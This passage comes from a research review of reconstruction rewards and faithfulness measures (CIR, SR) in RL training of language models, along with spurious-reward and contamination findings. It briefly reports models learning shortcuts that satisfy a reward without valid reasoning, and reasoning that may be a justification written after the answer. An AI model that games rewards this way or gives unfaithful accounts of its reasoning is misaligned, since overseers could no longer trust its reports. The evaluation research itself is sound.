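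These percentages don't measure how often each method is right overall, because the sample leaves out every question on which the solvers agreed. If the solvers disagree on 5% of questions, a lead of 28 points in this sample amounts to 1.4 points across all questions. Shao and colleagues don't report how often the solvers disagree, how they judged the solutions, or whether the judges knew which method had produced each one. Still, the result is in the same direction as those of the WikiSQL experiments, even though the two tasks have very different solutions.

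### Training data where a shortcut always works

Lewis and Fan (2019), in *Generative Question Answering*, tested a related idea with training data designed to mislead. They selected about 1,000 questions whose answer was the only date in the accompanying document, so a model could learn to pick the date without reading the question. The test documents contained several dates, so this shortcut no longer worked. Lewis and Fan built similar sets for numbers and people.

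One question asks which Bond producer would not confirm that a film had changed to suit Mexican authorities. The passage names only one producer, so the word "producer" gives away the answer. An ordinary model's training loss is then close to zero, so the model learns little from the rest of the question.

Their model, GQA, learns how probable each answer is given the document, and how probable the question is given the document and an answer. It returns the answer for which the product of these two probabilities is highest, as in a noisy-channel model. Because the loss includes every word of the question, the model still has something to learn after the answer is obvious. The table shows the percentage of answers that matched exactly; BiDAF and QANet are the ordinary models.

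| Method | Numbers | Dates | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| First item of the right type | 29.4 | 34.6 | 26.4 |
| BiDAF | 33.0 | 35.4 | 30.1 |
| QANet | 32.0 | 40.0 | 30.3 |
| GQA without the question | 37.2 | 35.6 | 32.6 |
| GQA | 58.5 | 64.7 | 53.1 |

The ordinary models did little better than rules that ignore the question. GQA beat them by more than 20 points on every set, which is far too much to be noise with test sets of this size.

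This is good evidence that learning to predict the question can keep a model from ignoring it, but weaker evidence that the check helps in weakly supervised training. GQA still predicts the question at test time, whereas Shao and colleagues discard their reverse model during training. The training documents also contained only one plausible answer, so GQA never had to choose between a correct solution and a spurious one.

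GQA also differs from BiDAF and QANet in architecture. When Lewis and Fan trained GQA without the question-prediction stage, exact matches on SQuAD, the reading benchmark from which the biased sets come, fell from 76.8% to 64.5%. They don't report the same comparison for the biased sets, where it would have been most useful.

GQA's advantage was also much smaller in a less extreme test, in which each paragraph contained an added distracting sentence. Its F1 was 47.3 in one version of the test and 57.8 in another, compared with 46.6 and 56.0 for the best earlier model. No later study appears to have repeated the biased-data experiment, and the models that GQA beat are much weaker than current ones.

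Lewis and Fan's ablations suggest a possible improvement to reverse models. The first stage of GQA's training pairs each question only with its correct answer, so the model can learn to generate typical questions while making little use of the answer. Lewis and Fan therefore added a second stage, which trains the model to give the question a higher probability with the correct answer than with up to 100 others. This raised exact matches from 72.3% to 76.8%. Shao and colleagues also train their reverse model without such comparisons. Weak supervision doesn't label which solutions are wrong, so the comparisons would have to use solutions to other questions about the same text.

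### Measuring free-form reasoning

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have trained a language model with a reconstruction reward and then measured whether its reasoning became more valid. Wang and colleagues evaluated their FLIP-trained models on five benchmarks that test answers and instruction following. The evaluations of DuPO and LEDOM also count correct final answers. A higher score on any of these evaluations could come from better reasoning or from more successful guessing.

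Measures that could help do exist. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, propose two of them. *Causal importance of reasoning* (CIR) measures how much the model's answer depends on what it has written. They cut off the reasoning after k tokens, make the model answer immediately, and record the probability p_k that it gives to its eventual answer. If the full reasoning has T tokens,

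CIR = (1/T) Σ JS(p_k, p_T), with the sum running over k from 1 to T.

JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two probabilities are equal and at most 1 bit. Suppose a solution has four equally long steps and the probability of the answer after each is 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9. If we measure only at the ends of the steps, the divergences are 0.53, 0.53, 0 and 0, so CIR is about 0.27. If the probability is already 0.9 before the model writes anything and stays there, CIR is zero, because the steps did not change how likely the model was to give that answer.

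*Sufficiency of reasoning* (SR) measures whether someone else could get the answer from the reasoning. After the answer is deleted from the text, another model, GPT-4o mini, works it out twice, once from the reasoning alone and once with the question as well. SR is 1 if the two answers agree and 0 otherwise. The reverse check also hides the question, but the aim is to recover the question rather than the answer.

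Yu and colleagues used these measures to study outcome-rewarded reinforcement learning on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of puzzles and problems with automatic graders. For a model with 3 billion parameters, CIR fell on 19 tasks and SR fell on 17. On tasks where both ended up low, a version that learned to answer without reasoning scored about 5 points higher on average. So the written reasoning contributed little on those tasks, even when accuracy had improved.

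They then added CIR or SR to the reward for correct answers. Training with either one generally raised both, and accuracy stayed about the same. Since a model could raise SR by restating the question in its reasoning, they also computed a stricter score that removes paraphrases of the question first, and that score rose too. This is the closest available evidence that a reward based on what can be recovered from the reasoning can improve it, although this reward is based on recovering the answer rather than the question.

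Attempts to combine such rewards went less well in two papers on *faithfulness*, the extent to which written reasoning reflects how the model actually reached its answer. In *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026), faithfulness improved slowly under a joint reward while correctness stagnated, as if the two rewards canceled out. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) rewarded vision-language models only when the answer was correct and the reasoning supported it. The models then learned shortcuts, such as relying on a correct caption in the prompt. A reconstruction reward could run into either problem, so it may not combine well with a reward for correct answers.

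CIR and SR also don't measure validity. In the earlier case, all the returns came from Tuesday's sales and the question is how many of Tuesday's apples customers kept. A solver that computes 12 − 8 instead of 8 − 4 also gets 4. If it really used that subtraction, CIR can be high. The other model can compute 12 − 8 with or without the question, so SR is probably 1.

The correct solution could even get a lower SR, because deleting every "4" from "8 − 4 = 4" removes a number that the other model needs. A reverse model is more likely to rank these two solutions correctly, because 12 − 8 leads naturally to a question about Monday and Tuesday.

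The validity of solutions has to be measured separately from the accuracy of answers. Human raters or LLM judges can grade the steps, but it's cheaper to use tasks where a program can check both the solution and the answer. *Limits of Generalization in RLVR* (2025) uses two such tasks, scheduling activities and finding the longest increasing subsequence in a list. On the scheduling task, outcome-rewarded training raised the chance of producing exactly the right sequence at least once in 256 attempts from 14% to 64%. On the other task, rewarding only the answer made the model stop writing out its reasoning after a few updates. Its answers became more accurate, but its sequences remained poor. WikiSQL showed the same gap between answers and solutions. Tasks like these two would suit a first test of a reconstruction reward.

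A complete study would still need CIR or something similar. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that a reward model reading only the text can't distinguish genuine reasoning from a justification written afterwards. A reverse model has the same limitation, so it could give a high score to a valid derivation even if the model that wrote it didn't use it to get the answer.

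### Why such studies need a random-reward control

Reinforcement learning can raise a model's scores even when the reward contains no information. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO, the group-based method that Wang and colleagues used with FLIP. They replaced the usual reward with progressively worse ones. The model started at 49.4% on MATH-500.

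| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The most common of 64 sampled answers | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing, since rewards were random | 21.4 |
| An answer in the required format | 13.8 |

A *spurious reward* in this sense has little or nothing to do with whether the answer is right, whereas a spurious solution reaches the right answer. Spurious rewards are relevant here because a reconstruction reward could also raise scores without improving the model's choice of solutions.

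The effect depends heavily on the model. In the same study, Llama and OLMo models gained little from spurious rewards, and some got worse. The paper attributes part of the difference to *code reasoning*, Qwen2.5-Math's habit of writing Python in its solutions without running it. Before training, 60.9% of its answers with code were correct, compared with 28.0% of those without. Spurious rewards raised the share of answers with code from 65% to over 90%.

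The 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* explains that random rewards can strengthen an existing habit because of clipping in GRPO. Clipping stops an update from pushing a token's probability further once it has moved too far from its old value, for example by more than 20%. *Reasoning or Memorization* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a token with a probability of 0.85, for which the limits are 0.68 and 1.02. No probability can exceed 1, so clipping here can block decreases but never increases, and the token tends to become more likely even though the rewards are random. If the probability is 0.5, the limits are 0.4 and 0.6, and the effects of blocking increases and decreases cancel out.

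Wu and colleagues argue that this mostly strengthens memory. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. It completed the remaining text word for word in 54.6% of cases, and its continuation contained the right answer in 53.6%. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, released after the Qwen model, Qwen completed none of the problems word for word and answered 2% correctly. The natural explanation is *contamination*: the test problems and their solutions were in the model's training data.

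To remove this factor, they generated new arithmetic problems with 5 or 10 steps and trained on those. Correct rewards steadily improved performance. Random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined performance.

Contamination probably explains most of the gain on MATH-500, but other causes may contribute. The experiment used bare arithmetic, which differs from competition problems in other ways besides being new, so it doesn't rule out that code reasoning also helps. Wu and colleagues also found that the untrained Qwen model does much better without the official chat format, so part of the apparent gain comes from the model adapting to that format. In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) found a small gain on LiveMathBench too. The gain was on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, wrong or random,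 and they suggest that it comes from better-structured answers.

These findings weaken some of the evidence for reconstruction rewards. DuPO's models include Qwen3-4B and two others built on Qwen, and its tests include AMC 2023 and AIME 2024, where Wu and colleagues found signs of contamination in Qwen2.5. Yan and colleagues found the same pattern in Qwen3-8B. DuPO also improved most of its models on AIME 2025, which is harder to explain by memorization, but a run with random rewards would have shown how much of the gain came from the reward. FLIP's training experiment used an OLMo model, which may be less prone to the effect. Its comparison with an LLM judge controls for the general effects of training only in the 0.8 to 1.1 points by which FLIP beat the judge, not in the rest of its gain.

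A good control for a reconstruction reward is to shuffle the reverse scores among the responses to each prompt. The rewards keep the same average and spread but no longer indicate which response fits the question. If training with shuffled scores works as well as training with the real ones, the gain didn't come from the check. Both runs should start from the model's best prompt format, and the study should use new problems and more than one model family.

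The study could also use Lewis and Fan's design, training on problems where a shortcut always gives the right answer and testing on problems where it doesn't. For instance, every training problem could be like the apple question, with the number of returns equal to the difference in sales. Only a model that learned to subtract, rather than copy the returns, would pass the test. The study could compare models trained with an outcome reward alone, with an added reconstruction reward, and with an added shuffled reconstruction reward, to see whether the check itself reduces learning of the shortcut.
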